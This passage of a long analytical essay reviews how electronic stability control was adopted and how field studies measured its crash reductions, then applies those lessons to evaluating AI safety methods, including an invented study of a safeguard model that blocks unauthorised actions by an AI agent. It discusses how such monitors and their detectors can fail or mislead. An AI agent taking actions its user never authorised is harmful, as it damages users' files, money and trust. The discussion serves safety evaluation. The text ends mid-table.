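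Mercedes acted within weeks anyway. *Mercedes and the Moose Test (A)*, a business school case (Diermeier and Marechal, 2003), describes how the media coverage threatened the launch. Jürgen Hubert, the head of the car division, told the press that suitable tyres and ESC would deal with the weakness (Business Standard). In January 1998 more than 450 journalists tried the improved car at a proving ground in France, according to *Analysis of driver-vehicle interactions in an evasive manoeuvre*. Mercedes made ESC standard on the A-Class in February, and it added ESC for free to the 18,000 cars it had already delivered. According to the company's own account, *The test that changed everything*, all Mercedes-Benz model series had ESC from 1999.

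Mercedes already sold ESC on large cars and would probably have extended it to compact cars eventually, but it is unlikely to have done so as early without the A-Class rollover. The company needed to restore confidence in the A-Class, and ESC would have done that even if it had later proved not to prevent crashes.

Early adoption also made the field studies possible. Mercedes-Benz and BMW built most of the cars in Dang's first sample. If every carmaker had waited for crash statistics before installing ESC, researchers would have had no cars with ESC to study.

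### Installation in the United States

The table lists American installation rates alongside the field studies. The figures up to 2006 come from Dang, those for 2007 and 2008 come from NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017), and the last figure is the rate carmakers were planning in 2006.

| Model year | New vehicles with ESC | Field studies published in that calendar year |
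|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 9.7% | Aga and Okada; first Swedish results |
| 2004 | 15.9% | Dang's preliminary note (September); Farmer (October) |
| 2005 | 19.2% (expected) | Kreiss and colleagues |
| 2006 | 28.6% (expected) | Farmer's update; Green and Woodrooffe; second Swedish study |
| 2007 | Cars 22%, LTVs 53% | Dang's full report; Scully and Newstead |
| 2008 | Cars 25%, LTVs 69% | |
| 2011 | 71% (planned) | |

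The American studies can't explain why the installation rate doubled between 2003 and 2005. A model year usually begins in the autumn of the previous calendar year, so 2005 models were already reaching dealers when Dang and Farmer published their first estimates. Carmakers also decide on equipment well in advance. For example, when NHTSA proposed in September 2006 to make ESC compulsory, its proposal already included the 71 percent planned for 2011. The first model year the studies could have affected much is 2006.

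The rate rose faster in 2006, by about 9 points, after rising 3 the year before. In early 2005, Tyrepress' *2005 is the Year of ESP* (2005) reported that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had announced they would make ESC standard on most of their SUVs by 2006. That was within months of the first American estimates. The companies may have been responding to the studies, or they may have already made these plans and found a good occasion to announce them.

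Dang's figures for different classes of vehicle help to separate these possibilities. Between model years 2003 and 2006, the share with ESC rose from 4.9 to 26.6 percent for domestic trucks (a group that includes SUVs), but only from 3.5 to 10.0 percent for domestic cars. Among imports, it rose from 31.8 to 73.5 percent for trucks and from 36.6 to 54.3 percent for cars. The share rose faster for trucks, as we would expect if the claim were true, but trucks were already gaining ESC faster before anyone published a separate estimate for SUVs. From 2003 to 2004, the share rose by 17 percentage points for imported trucks and by 9 for imported cars.

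Worry about rollovers better explains that early lead. SUVs were known to roll over more often than cars, and in 2001 NHTSA had added rollover resistance to its ratings for buyers. The ratings couldn't measure ESC's main benefit, keeping the vehicle on the road, so they gave carmakers only a limited reason to install it. Carmakers responded largely by making SUVs wider. But rollovers were in the news, and ESC suppliers used the publicity. In September 2003, a year before Dang's first estimate, Volvo joined a public awareness campaign by the ESC supplier Continental Teves under the heading "Partner to Reduce Rollovers and Save Lives" (Volvo Cars, 2003).

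The claim that evidence drove adoption is harder to support for ordinary cars. The share of new American cars with ESC rose only from 20 percent in model year 2006 to 25 percent in 2008, five years after the first field study. It then rose to 47 percent in 2009, when the federal requirement began to take effect, and to 92 percent in 2011.

Cost probably slowed the adoption of ESC in cars. NHTSA put the price of ESC at $111 per vehicle if the vehicle already had antilock brakes and $479 if it didn't, and more cars than light trucks lacked antilock brakes. NHTSA expected the ESC requirement to add an average of $90 to the cost of a car and $29 to the cost of a light truck, beyond what carmakers already planned. The agency thought ESC was too expensive for carmakers to install on every vehicle voluntarily.

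### Why the fleet lags behind

The share of vehicles on the road with ESC was much lower than the share of new ones. Suppose that new vehicles make up a fraction r of the fleet each year and that the vehicles people scrap are old ones without ESC. Then

fleet share next year = fleet share this year + r × installation rate

If new vehicles make up 6 percent of the fleet each year, the 2003 to 2006 model years raised the share of vehicles on the road with ESC by 0.06 × (9.7 + 15.9 + 19.2 + 28.6), or 4.4 percentage points. Including the few bought before 2003, about one in twenty vehicles on the road had ESC when nearly three in ten new ones did. Even when every new vehicle has ESC, the share on the road grows by only 6 points a year.

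The actual figures show the same delay. By NHTSA's count, carmakers had built about 118 million vehicles with ESC by 2014, equal to 46.5 percent of the 254 million registered, even though every new vehicle had come with it since model year 2012. The count is approximate because it leaves out models older than 2006 and does not subtract scrapped vehicles.

### Sweden

Sweden comes closest to a case of carmakers and buyers adopting ESC because of the evidence. A campaign to increase sales of ESC began there in mid-2003, when about 15 percent of new cars had it. Four years later the share was over 90 percent, and by late 2008 it was around 98 percent, although no law required ESC. RoadSafe's *Choose ESC* gives 93 percent for the first half of 2007, compared with 47 percent for Europe as a whole.

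The evidence and the campaign came partly from the same people. The European Commission's *Electronic stability control* dates the first Swedish field study, by Lie, Tingvall and colleagues, to 2003, the year the campaign began. *Control order* (Mathioudakis, 2005) describes Claes Tingvall as both director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration and chairman of Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe and gives them star ratings. So Tingvall had helped measure the benefit and was also in a position to press importers and advise buyers.

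The same four researchers later described the campaign, in which government, public agencies, insurers and the car trade relied on market methods. They attributed the rise in ESC to this coordinated strategy. But they were judging their own work, and the timing of the rise doesn't show that the campaign caused it.

Britain gives a rough idea of what might have happened otherwise. About 20 percent of new cars there had ESC in 2003 and 48 percent in 2007, according to RoadSafe's *ESC installation to count in NCAP Star Rating*. Sweden started from a similar level and had the same studies available, but its share rose by nearly 80 points, compared with Britain's 28. Some of the difference may be due to Sweden's long icy winters and to its home makes, Volvo and Saab, which sold mostly larger cars, the kind that tended to get ESC first.

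Car magazine's *Euro NCAP Slams UK Safety Record* reported that every version of the Suzuki Swift sold in Sweden had ESC, while buyers in Finland, Latvia and Spain could not get it on any version. Finnish winters are at least as icy as Swedish ones. Neither the evidence for ESC nor the need for it explains the difference. A campaign directed at importers could explain it, though Suzuki may have had other commercial reasons.

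### The rest of Europe

Most of these estimates come from Bosch, which sold ESC and so had an interest in publicising the countries that lagged. Green Motor's *ESP in the EU* (2005) repeats the figures for 2004, and The Auto Channel (2008) repeats those for Germany, Spain and Italy in 2007.

| New cars with ESC | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 64% | 79% |
| Spain | 30% | 57% |
| UK | 24% | 48% |
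| Italy | 20% | 42% |
| Europe | 36% | 50% |

Most of Germany's adoption of ESC came within about a year of the first field studies, too early for them to have been the main cause. Germany was also home to Bosch and Mercedes, and the A-Class affair had made the system famous there. In Japan, where Aga and Okada had done the first crash count, Tyrepress put the 2004 adoption rate at no more than about 10 percent. Having the first evidence did not put Japan ahead, though people there may have needed longer to react.

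Euro NCAP concluded that the differences between countries were not technical. Its secretary general, Adrian Hobbs, told AM Online that carmakers respond to what customers demand, and that customers would demand ESC only once they knew of its benefits. A survey for the European Commission, cited in European Rubber Journal's *Bridgestone supports campaign to fit stability control systems*, had found that few did. When Euro NCAP criticised Kia, a spokesman replied in What Car?'s *Shamed* that people didn't want ESC and that only 2 percent of new Kias had it. Buyers of the American models that IIHS studied had also rarely paid for ESC as an option.

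Most people who bought cars with ESC had not chosen the feature, so installation rates are weak evidence of what buyers believed. The rates mostly reflect which cars people bought and what equipment the manufacturer or importer had made standard. Suppliers did use crash studies in their marketing. Bosch, for example, cited results from DaimlerChrysler and Toyota in a product announcement that the trade site Just Auto carried.

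Price mattered in Europe too. Euro NCAP's 2008 survey found that executive cars usually had ESC as standard in every country, while superminis had it much less often (The Auto Channel, 2008). But it found clear differences between makes in the same price range, which production costs can't easily explain. National wealth doesn't easily explain the differences between countries either, since Latvia and Lithuania, both much poorer than Britain, had a higher rate of ESC, at 65 percent.

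### Ratings and expected laws

Consumer ratings can give a carmaker a reason to install a device that few buyers ask for, if the rating depends on the device. For years Euro NCAP's star ratings did not depend on ESC. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), Sweden, Ireland and Norway had the highest shares of five-star cars among cars sold in 2008. Yet Ireland was near the bottom of Euro NCAP's survey of ESC, so Irish buyers were getting cars with good crash protection but no stability control.

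From January 2009, only cars with ESC could get five stars from Euro NCAP, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. The Australasian programme had announced the same condition for 2008. In the US, IIHS required ESC for its Top Safety Pick award starting with the 2007 models. These changes probably helped, but they came too late to explain most of the earlier growth. The European installation rate had already risen from 36 percent in 2004 to 55 percent in 2008. In March 2009, the European Parliament voted to make ESC compulsory, so the star rule's effect on later installation can't be separated from that of the coming law.

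The same problem affects carmakers' plans to fit ESC to 71 percent of new vehicles in the United States by 2011. The plans predate the final federal rule, but in August 2005 Congress had instructed NHTSA to write a standard to prevent rollovers using "stability enhancing technologies". Any carmaker making plans after that had reason to expect that ESC would soon be compulsory. Competition may also have encouraged adoption, since a company that left ESC off its SUVs in 2006 would have been competing with three large American rivals that had promised it.

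### How much of the adoption did the evidence cause?

American studies of ESC can explain at most roughly 28 percentage points of its adoption in the US before it was required. In model year 2008, the last before the requirement began to take effect, 25 percent of cars and 69 percent of light trucks and vans had ESC, or about 47 percent overall if the two classes sold in equal numbers. About 19 percent of vehicles already had it by model year 2005, before carmakers could have reacted to the studies. Rollover publicity and the expected law must account for some of the remaining 28 points.

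The evidence had its clearest effect on public bodies. In Sweden, the people who produced it could act on it themselves. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Transport Accident Commission chose to promote ESC because of its proven benefits, according to *Penetration of Electronic Stability Control and Curtain Airbags in the Victorian market* (2010). NHTSA relied on crash studies in deciding to require ESC. Carmakers then responded to campaigns, ratings and laws that were partly based on the evidence, even if they would not have responded to the evidence directly. So the studies probably caused much of the later adoption, but very little of it through buyers who had read about them and asked for ESC.

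Installation rates would have been a poor guide to risk without crash data. In 2004 they were about three times as high in Germany as in Italy, and later they were 100 percent for Swifts in Sweden and zero for Swifts in Finland. The rates varied with price, publicity and importers' decisions rather than with how well ESC worked, and these factors could have produced the same rates for a device that prevented no crashes.

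## Did the benefit hold after the mandate?

ESC kept preventing crashes as it spread from luxury cars to ordinary ones, but in light trucks and vans (LTVs) it reduced fatal rollovers by less than the first studies suggested. Most of the later evidence comes from crashes before model year 2012, when US law first required ESC on every new light vehicle. The main exception is an NHTSA evaluation from October 2025, whose data end in 2015.

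### Larger samples and more ordinary vehicles

In 2010, Charles Farmer of IIHS updated his comparison of crashes per registered vehicle with ten years of data. Models with ESC had 33 percent fewer fatal crashes than earlier versions without it. Sivinski (2011), in *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control*, breaks Farmer's results down by type, with a 49 percent reduction for single-vehicle crashes and 20 percent for multi-vehicle ones.

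Sivinski repeated Dang's evaluation for NHTSA, using fatal crashes from 1997 to 2009 and control crashes much like hers. He compared the last two model years without ESC to the first two with it. Fatal first-event rollovers fell by 56 percent for cars (95 percent interval 24 to 75) and 74 percent for LTVs (65 to 81). But his data included only 70 car rollovers. The 25 models he added to Dang's list were nearly all SUVs, crossovers and vans, and the few cars among them were mostly sporty ones such as the Honda S2000. He therefore couldn't determine whether ESC worked as well in family saloons.

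Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, had far more data than Sivinski, including about seven times as many control crashes for cars. He used fatal crashes from 1994 to 2011, covering 59 car models and 54 LTV models, with up to three model years on either side of the switch to ESC. By then, cheaper high-selling cars and pickups had begun to get ESC.

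Kahane also accounted for a newer confounder, rollover curtains, which are air bags that protect people when a vehicle tips over. Many LTVs got these curtains at about the same time as ESC, so he left 19 of the 54 LTV models out of the rollover analysis.

The table shows how NHTSA's estimates of the percentage reduction in fatal crashes changed. An asterisk means the result is not statistically significant.

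| Type of fatal crash | Dang (2007) | Sivinski (2011) | Kahane (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-event rollover, cars | 70 | 56 | 60 |
| First-event rollover, LTVs | 88 | 74 | 74 |
| Other single-vehicle, cars | 29 | 47 | 31 |
| Other single-vehicle, LTVs | 47 | 45 | 46 |
| At fault in a multi-vehicle crash, cars | 19* | 18* | 16 |
| At fault in a multi-vehicle crash, LTVs | 34 | 21 | 16 |

The "other single-vehicle" rows exclude crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but the definitions differ slightly. Dang's figures cover run-off-road crashes, and Sivinski's cover collisions with fixed objects.

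Ordinary cars seem to have benefited about as much as luxury ones. Apart from rollovers, the estimate for cars was almost the same in 2014 as in 2007, even though the mix of cars had changed considerably. Sivinski's 47 percent estimate was probably due to chance. Kahane considered it implausibly high because it exceeded the figure for light trucks and vans, and he attributed it to a shortage of data.

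The fall from 88 to 74 percent for LTV rollovers probably has more than one cause. Dang's sample contained only 8 fatal rollovers of LTVs with ESC, while Kahane's contained 104. Their confidence intervals overlapped between 77 and 79 percent, so chance could account for much of the difference. The vehicles had also changed. Sivinski found that ESC tended to have smaller effects in newer LTV models than in older ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. He suggested two possible reasons, that later LTVs were more stable even without ESC and that his sample included more car-like crossovers, but further analysis did not identify a specific cause.

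The estimated reduction in at-fault collisions of LTVs fell by about half, from 34 percent in Dang's study to 16 percent in Kahane's, with an interval of 8 to 24 percent. Dang's estimate was significant only by NHTSA's lenient one-sided test, and estimates that barely reach significance in a small sample are often too high. Kahane also had enough data to show a significant reduction in at-fault collisions for cars, the first in NHTSA's series.

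More data also removed most of the concern about pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the vehicle. Dang had found a non-significant 36 percent increase for cars in fatal crashes involving these people, in a category that also included animals. Kahane found a 6 percent reduction for cars and an 11 percent increase for LTVs, neither significant.

Farmer and NHTSA still disagreed about the overall effect. Sivinski, using almost the same models as Farmer, estimated that ESC reduced all fatal crashes by 23 percent for cars and 20 percent for LTVs, compared with Farmer's 33 percent. If ESC had also prevented 13 percent of the control crashes, Sivinski's totals would rise to 33 and 30 percent, close to Farmer's. But his reductions in single-vehicle crashes would be 56 and 60 percent, well above Farmer's 49. It's also hard to see how ESC could prevent that many crashes in which someone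 else hits a parked or slow-moving vehicle. Some of Farmer's larger effect may therefore come from other differences between older and newer versions of the same model.

Readers can recalculate Kahane's main results because he printed the counts behind them and listed the codes that mark a driver as at fault. NHTSA releases the FARS data every year. For car rollovers, he had 1,437 control crashes and 353 rollovers without ESC, and 986 control crashes and 98 rollovers with it. The odds ratio is (98/353) / (986/1,437), or 0.405, which gives the 60 percent reduction.

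### Would these crashes have fallen without ESC?

Sivinski also tested his method on vehicles without ESC. He compared the third and fourth model years before ESC with the last two years before it, treating the later pair as if it had ESC. Since neither pair did, he should have found no effect, but he found a significant reduction for several models, all LTVs.

Something other than ESC was therefore making these vehicles less prone to the relevant crashes. Sivinski thought the likely cause was many small improvements in stability, but he could not identify them. He did not correct his estimates because he could not know whether the improvement had continued at the same rate after ESC arrived. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn's study of national trends also found that relevant crashes had mostly been declining before ESC.

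The bias matters more for small effects than for large ones. Suppose the relevant crashes would have fallen by 10 percent relative to control crashes even without ESC. Kahane's odds ratio for LTV rollovers would then rise from 0.26 to 0.26/0.9, or 0.29, and the estimated reduction would shrink from 74 to 71 percent. The estimated reduction would shrink from 31 to 24 percent for other single-vehicle crashes of cars, and from 16 to 7 percent for at-fault collisions. Kahane's comparison may be slightly more exposed to this bias than Sivinski's, because he allowed up to three model years on each side instead of two.

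### Crashes after the mandate

Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, studied crashes from 2013 to 2015, after the requirement had taken full effect. She compared the last model years without ESC to the first with it, for 122 models including the Toyota Corolla, Ford Focus and Ford F-150 pickup, but did not test the effect of the mandate itself. Many of these vehicles were no longer new, and a Jeep Grand Cherokee from 2006, the first model year in her ESC group, was about seven to nine years old at the time of the crashes. Her study therefore gives some evidence that ESC still works as vehicles age.

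Her data came from the General Estimates System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. She modelled the probability p that a vehicle in a crash had been in a single-vehicle, first-event rollover:

ln(p) = −5.52 − 0.65 × ESC + 0.54 × LTV + 0.044 × speed

ESC and LTV are each 1 or 0, as in Dang's regression, and speed is the police estimate of travel speed in miles per hour. The equation predicts the logarithm of a probability, so exponentiating a coefficient gives a ratio of risks. The unrounded ESC coefficient, −0.6475, gives a ratio of 0.523, which means the risk was 47.7 percent lower with ESC (95 percent interval, 16 to 67 percent).

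Webb also fitted a logistic regression but misstated its result in the abstract, writing that vehicles with ESC were 51.6 percent less likely to be in such a rollover. The odds ratio was 0.516, so the odds with ESC were 51.6 percent of the odds without it, a reduction of 48.4 percent. The mistake does not affect the main estimate of 47.7 percent, which comes from the other model. Readers can find the mistake because Webb printed the coefficients, the software output and her code.

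The interval is wide partly because the sample, which represents about 1.6 million vehicles in crashes, contains only 217 rollovers. Webb also had to leave out the 51 percent of vehicles whose travel speed was missing. She saw no reason to doubt that the speeds were missing at random. That is hard to verify, since police may record speed more carefully after some kinds of crash than others. But this would distort the odds ratio only if the pattern differed between vehicles with and without ESC.

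Her comparison group may make ESC look less effective than it is. She compared rollovers with all other crashes, including other kinds of single-vehicle crash, many of which ESC can also prevent. About 10 percent of the vehicles in her data were in those crashes. Before adjustment, 1.21 percent of the crashed vehicles without ESC and 0.51 percent of those with it had been in the relevant rollovers, a reduction of 58 percent. Adjusting for speed and vehicle type lowered the reduction to 47.7 percent. At high speed, more of the other crashes probably involve a loss of control, so comparing vehicles at the same speed may hide part of ESC's effect.

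Sivinski had estimated a larger reduction of 67 percent (interval 51 to 78 percent) from the same national sample for 1997 to 2009. The two results differ by about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce, and the methods also differ. Webb's study shows that ESC still prevented rollovers after the mandate, but it is too imprecise to show whether the effect had weakened.

### How NHTSA estimates lives saved

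NHTSA calculates the number of lives saved from the number of people who died. Let N be the number who would have died in vehicles with ESC if the device had not been there, and let E be its effectiveness. The number who actually died is then F = N × (1 − E). The number saved is N − F, so

lives saved = F × E / (1 − E)

NHTSA used Kahane's estimates of ESC's effectiveness, 37.8 percent for cars and 55.9 percent for LTVs, which cover all single-vehicle crashes except those that begin with hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal. In 2015, 1,411 people died in these crashes in cars with standard ESC, and 861 died in LTVs with standard ESC.

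- Cars: 1,411 × 0.378 / 0.622 = 857
- LTVs: 861 × 0.559 / 0.441 = 1,091

These add up to 1,949 before rounding, but that precision is misleading because the formula is sensitive to E. The total would be about 1,450 with the lower ends of Kahane's two intervals (30 percent for cars and 50 percent for LTVs) and about 2,500 with the upper ends (45 and 61 percent). The calculation also assumes that deaths fall by the same percentage as the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

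NHTSA's estimate is conservative because it leaves out multi-vehicle crashes, where Kahane also found a benefit. It also leaves out the 1,351 people who died in single-vehicle crashes in models with optional ESC, since the VIN does not show which of those vehicles had it.

The series of estimates began with NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved Annually by Electronic Stability Control* (2011), and later editions revised it repeatedly. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2008–2010* (2012) raised the figures for 2008 and 2009 slightly. The estimate for 2011 changed much more. It was 1,045 lives saved in NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2009-2011* (2013), 859 in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2008–2012* (2014), and 896 in NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability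 Control, 2010–2014* (2016).

| Year of crashes | 2011 edition | 2012 edition | 2013 edition | 2016 edition | 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 487 | | | | |
| 2008 | 620 | 634 | | | |
| 2009 | 684 | 705 | 705 | | |
| 2010 | | 863 | 876 | 682 | |
| 2011 | | | 1,045 | 896 | 896 |
| 2012 | | | | 1,225 | 1,225 |
| 2013 | | | | 1,366 | 1,380 |
| 2014 | | | | 1,580 | 1,575 |
| 2015 | | | | | 1,949 |

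Most of the fall in the 2011 figure came from the new effectiveness estimates. The 2013 edition used 55 percent for cars and 50 percent for LTVs. Applying Kahane's values to the same deaths gives 836 lives saved instead of 1,045. NHTSA later identified more of the vehicles as having ESC, which raised the number again.

The 2013 edition also swapped the values for cars and LTVs. Sivinski's tables give 50 percent for cars and 55 percent for LTVs, but his summary reverses them, and NHTSA used the summary. NHTSA estimated that ESC saved 634 people in cars and 411 in LTVs. The correct values give about 520 and 500, so the total hardly changes, at about 1,020.

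The 2016 edition contains a simpler mistake. Its summary gives the number of lives ESC saved from 2010 to 2014 as more than 4,100, and its table gives the total as 4,169, but that total covers only 2010 to 2013. With 2014 included, it is 5,749.

The rise in NHTSA's estimates of lives saved does not show that the benefit held, because NHTSA calculates them with a fixed value for effectiveness, E. If ESC had stopped working in 2014, deaths in vehicles that had it, F, would have risen, and the formula would have given a larger number of lives saved. To detect a change in the benefit, researchers have to measure E again.

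The series also covers every vehicle with standard ESC, including those built before the law required it, so it is not an estimate of what the mandate saved. For federal vehicle safety standards as a whole, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 percent of the net benefits from 1968 to 2019 to NHTSA's requirements and the rest to equipment that manufacturers introduced voluntarily.

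### Was the forecast right?

In 2007, NHTSA forecast from the early field results that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. ESC saved an estimated 1,949 lives in 2015, but fewer than half of the vehicles had it by then.

NHTSA's 2016 edition gives the share of the fleet with ESC in 2014 as 38.8 percent, while the 2017 edition gives 46.5 percent for the same year. The earlier edition counts 99 million vehicles with ESC through model year 2014. Adding the nearly 20 million built with ESC in model year 2015 gives the later edition's total of 118 million, so 46.5 percent is closer to the share in 2015.

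Dividing 1,949 by 0.465 gives about 4,200 lives saved a year with ESC on every vehicle, which is below the lower end of the forecast. This calculation is too crude because it assumes that vehicles without ESC had the same risk as the newer ones with it, and because the 1,949 leaves out vehicles with optional ESC.

A better way is to estimate how many of the people who died in 2015 would have survived with ESC. About 9,800 people died in the relevant single-vehicle crashes that year, including 2,272 in vehicles with standard ESC and 1,351 in models with optional ESC. That leaves about 6,170 in vehicles without it. Kahane's estimates imply that ESC would have saved 38 percent of these people if all the vehicles were cars and 56 percent if all were LTVs, or 2,300 to 3,400 lives. Adding the 1,949 lives already saved gives a total of 4,300 to 5,400.

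Models with optional ESC add about 600 lives saved a year to the estimate if none of the vehicles that crashed had it, and about 1,100 if all of them did. The total is then between 4,900 and 6,500 lives saved a year, not counting any benefit in multi-vehicle crashes.

The lower end of the forecast therefore looks realistic for a year like 2015, but the upper end looks too high. Reaching it would require ESC to save several thousand people a year in multi-vehicle crashes, which is unlikely with a 16 percent reduction in at-fault involvement. Some of the gap exists because NHTSA made the forecast when many more people were dying in cars and light trucks than the 22,441 who died in 2015. ESC caused part of that decline, but safer vehicles and other changes also left fewer deaths for it to prevent.

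NHTSA's later *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a larger total, about 40,000 deaths prevented in 2019, but that figure can't extend this comparison because it combines ESC with seat belts, air bags and many other technologies.

### Why the comparison group disappears

Induced exposure analysis requires data on crashes of vehicles without ESC, and the US has fewer of these crashes every year as people scrap old vehicles. In 2013, NHTSA expected vehicles without ESC to become rare on American roads within 10 to 15 years.

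First, estimates become less precise. Kahane's estimate for car rollovers has an interval from 49 to 68 percent. If the cars without ESC had been in only one-twentieth as many crashes, with 72 control crashes and 18 rollovers, the interval would run from 29 to 77 percent. Even with unlimited data on crashes of cars with ESC, it would narrow only to about 32 to 76 percent. Webb stopped at 2015 because NHTSA replaced its national crash sample in 2016, and she expected the new one to contain too few of the older vehicles she needed.

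The remaining cars without ESC also become harder to compare with new ones. In 2026, the newest of them in America are about 15 years old, so a comparison would mix the effect of ESC with the effects of worn tyres, different owners and every other safety improvement since 2011. Researchers can avoid this by following the same pairs of model years as they age, but then they learn only about the ESC systems of that period.

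Other kinds of studies don't fully replace the lost comparison between cars with and without ESC. The Finnish study by Koisaari and colleagues, which used distances driven, also needed cars without ESC. National trends can still be tracked when every car has ESC, but they combine its effect with those of other changes on the roads.

Newer cars are also harder to study because many have automatic emergency braking and other driver aids, some of which may prevent the same crashes as ESC or change how people drive. Nobody sells these cars without ESC, so crash records can't show how many more crashes they would have without it. An estimate of the lives ESC saves in 2026 would have to use its measured effectiveness in vehicles built more than a decade earlier.

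## What would equally strong evidence for an AI safety method look like?

The evidence for ESC is strong because researchers counted crashes on ordinary roads, compared similar cars with and without the device, and ran checks that could have proved them wrong. Equally strong evidence for an AI safety method would have to meet seven requirements.

1. **Count a harm in ordinary use.** Antilock brakes passed their track tests but hardly reduced deaths. For an AI system, the count would cover events such as lost files or payments that nobody approved. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue from engineering disasters that good benchmark results are necessary but don't establish safety, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.
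2. **Know how much people use the system.** Most ESC researchers had to infer use from control crashes or registrations, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can count sessions directly.
3. **Compare versions that are otherwise alike.** Page and Cuny couldn't separate ESC from emergency brake assist on the Renault Laguna. The same problem arises if a company releases a new filter together with a new model.
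4. **Predict which failures should fall and which should not.** The pattern across crash types was some of the best evidence that ESC itself, and not careful driving, prevented the crashes. An AI company could do better than Dang and publish its list before any results are out, though this may take some work. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.
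5. **Have parties with different interests repeat the study.** The first crash count, from Toyota, became much more credible once a regulator, an insurers' institute and Swedish researchers had also found large reductions.
6. **Publish data that others can reanalyse.** Kahane and Webb both printed enough detail for readers to check their main results.
7. **Keep measuring after adoption.** Later studies found a smaller effect of ESC on LTV rollovers than the first ones had. A method also needs a new measurement when a company moves it to another product. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the 737 MAX. The version on the MAX had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

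### One study in full

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a system that operates software to carry out tasks for the user, such as sending email, editing files and buying things. As a safeguard, the company has built a second model that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any the user did not authorise.

The response outcome is an action that the user didn't authorise and that took effect, such as sending a contract to someone the user never mentioned. Blocked actions don't count, and the company can't treat them as prevented harms either, because some would have been harmless. Similarly, ESC brakes a wheel far more often than it prevents a crash.

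The control outcome is a mistake within an authorised task, such as a wrong total in a spreadsheet. The safeguard checks only whether the user allowed the action, so it should not affect these mistakes. The company can also predict that unauthorised actions will fall most where they plainly contradict the user's instructions, and least where the safeguard lacks the relevant facts, such as who owns a shared folder.

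The company then has to say which tools and tasks the study covers. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model's risks without defining the conditions it is meant to operate in. A result from office work would be weak evidence about an agent that manages a hospital's servers.

Next, the company randomly assigns each customer account to have the safeguard or not. Researchers could not do this in the ESC field studies because buyers chose their own cars. With enough accounts, random assignment makes the two groups similar even in traits that nobody records, such as how cautious users are. The company should assign whole accounts rather than single sessions, because a user may change how they work after the safeguard blocks something. Colleagues who share files should be in the same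 group.

After 8 million sessions in each group, the counts might look like this. All of them are invented.

| Invented counts | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Control errors | 4,000 | 4,080 |
| Unauthorised actions | 80 | 49 |

The calculation is the same as for Dang's crashes. The group with the safeguard had 1.02 times as many control errors, so without any effect it should have had about 82 unauthorised actions. It had 49. The odds ratio is 0.60, which means the safeguard prevented an estimated 40 percent of unauthorised actions. The standard error of its logarithm is

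√(1/4,000 + 1/4,080 + 1/80 + 1/49) = 0.183

and the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from 14 to 58 percent.

Because the company knows the number of sessions, it can also compare the rates directly. The ratio is 49/80, a reduction of 39 percent, and this should be the main result. The control errors serve as a check. If they had also fallen by about 40 percent, the safeguard might have made the agent so slow or hesitant that people gave it less to do. Harm per session would then be lower mainly because users were getting less work out of each session.

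### Where random assignment is possible

A company can justify leaving some users without a safeguard while it doesn't know whether the safeguard helps, especially if the safeguard also blocks legitimate actions. Many companies could test a safeguard at little cost by introducing it gradually and choosing at random which accounts get it first. They can also randomly assign accounts to an old safeguard or a new one, so that everyone has some protection. A method that changes the model's training is more expensive to test, because the company has to train and serve two models that differ only in that method.

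Random assignment is a poor choice for the most severe harms. No responsible company would switch off a filter against help with biological weapons for half of its users to measure the filter's effect. Random assignment also works less well against deliberate misuse, because someone whose request fails in one account can open others until one of them lacks the safeguard. Some of the misuse blocked in the protected group would then move to the unprotected group, making the safeguard look more effective than it is.

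### Finding the harmful actions

Police write crash reports without knowing whether anyone will use them to evaluate ESC. In the AI study, someone would have to search 16 million sessions for about 130 unauthorised actions. People can't read that many sessions, so the company would need a detector, and the detector's errors could distort the result in several ways.

- If it misses half of the unauthorised actions in both groups, the ratio stays the same, but the study needs twice as many sessions.
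- If it raises one false alarm per 100,000 sessions, it adds about 80 false cases to each group. The counts become 160 and 129, and the apparent reduction shrinks from 39 to 19 percent. People can correct this by checking all 289 flagged sessions, provided they don't know which group each session came from.
- If it recognises only the actions that the safeguard also recognises, it finds 31 cases without the safeguard and none with it. The safeguard then appears to prevent everything, although 49 unauthorised actions took place.

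The last error is the most dangerous because it makes the safeguard look much more effective than it is. A company could easily make this error by using the same model as both safeguard and detector. The detector should therefore be a different system, and user complaints should provide a second source of cases.

### How many sessions the study needs

Suppose the safeguard really prevents 40 percent of unauthorised actions, and the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a two-sided 5 percent test. If there are many control errors and the groups are of equal size, the number of harmful events it needs in the unprotected group is about

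(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

where R is the true relative risk, here 0.6. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × 2.67 / 0.261, or about 80 events. At one event per 100,000 sessions, that takes 8 million sessions in each group. If control errors were as rare as unauthorised actions, and the company relied on them to measure use, it would need about 140 events instead of 80.

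The table gives approximate numbers for other effects and rarer harms.

| True reduction | Events needed without the safeguard | Sessions per group, 1 event per 100,000 | Sessions per group, 1 per million | Sessions per group, 1 per 100 million |
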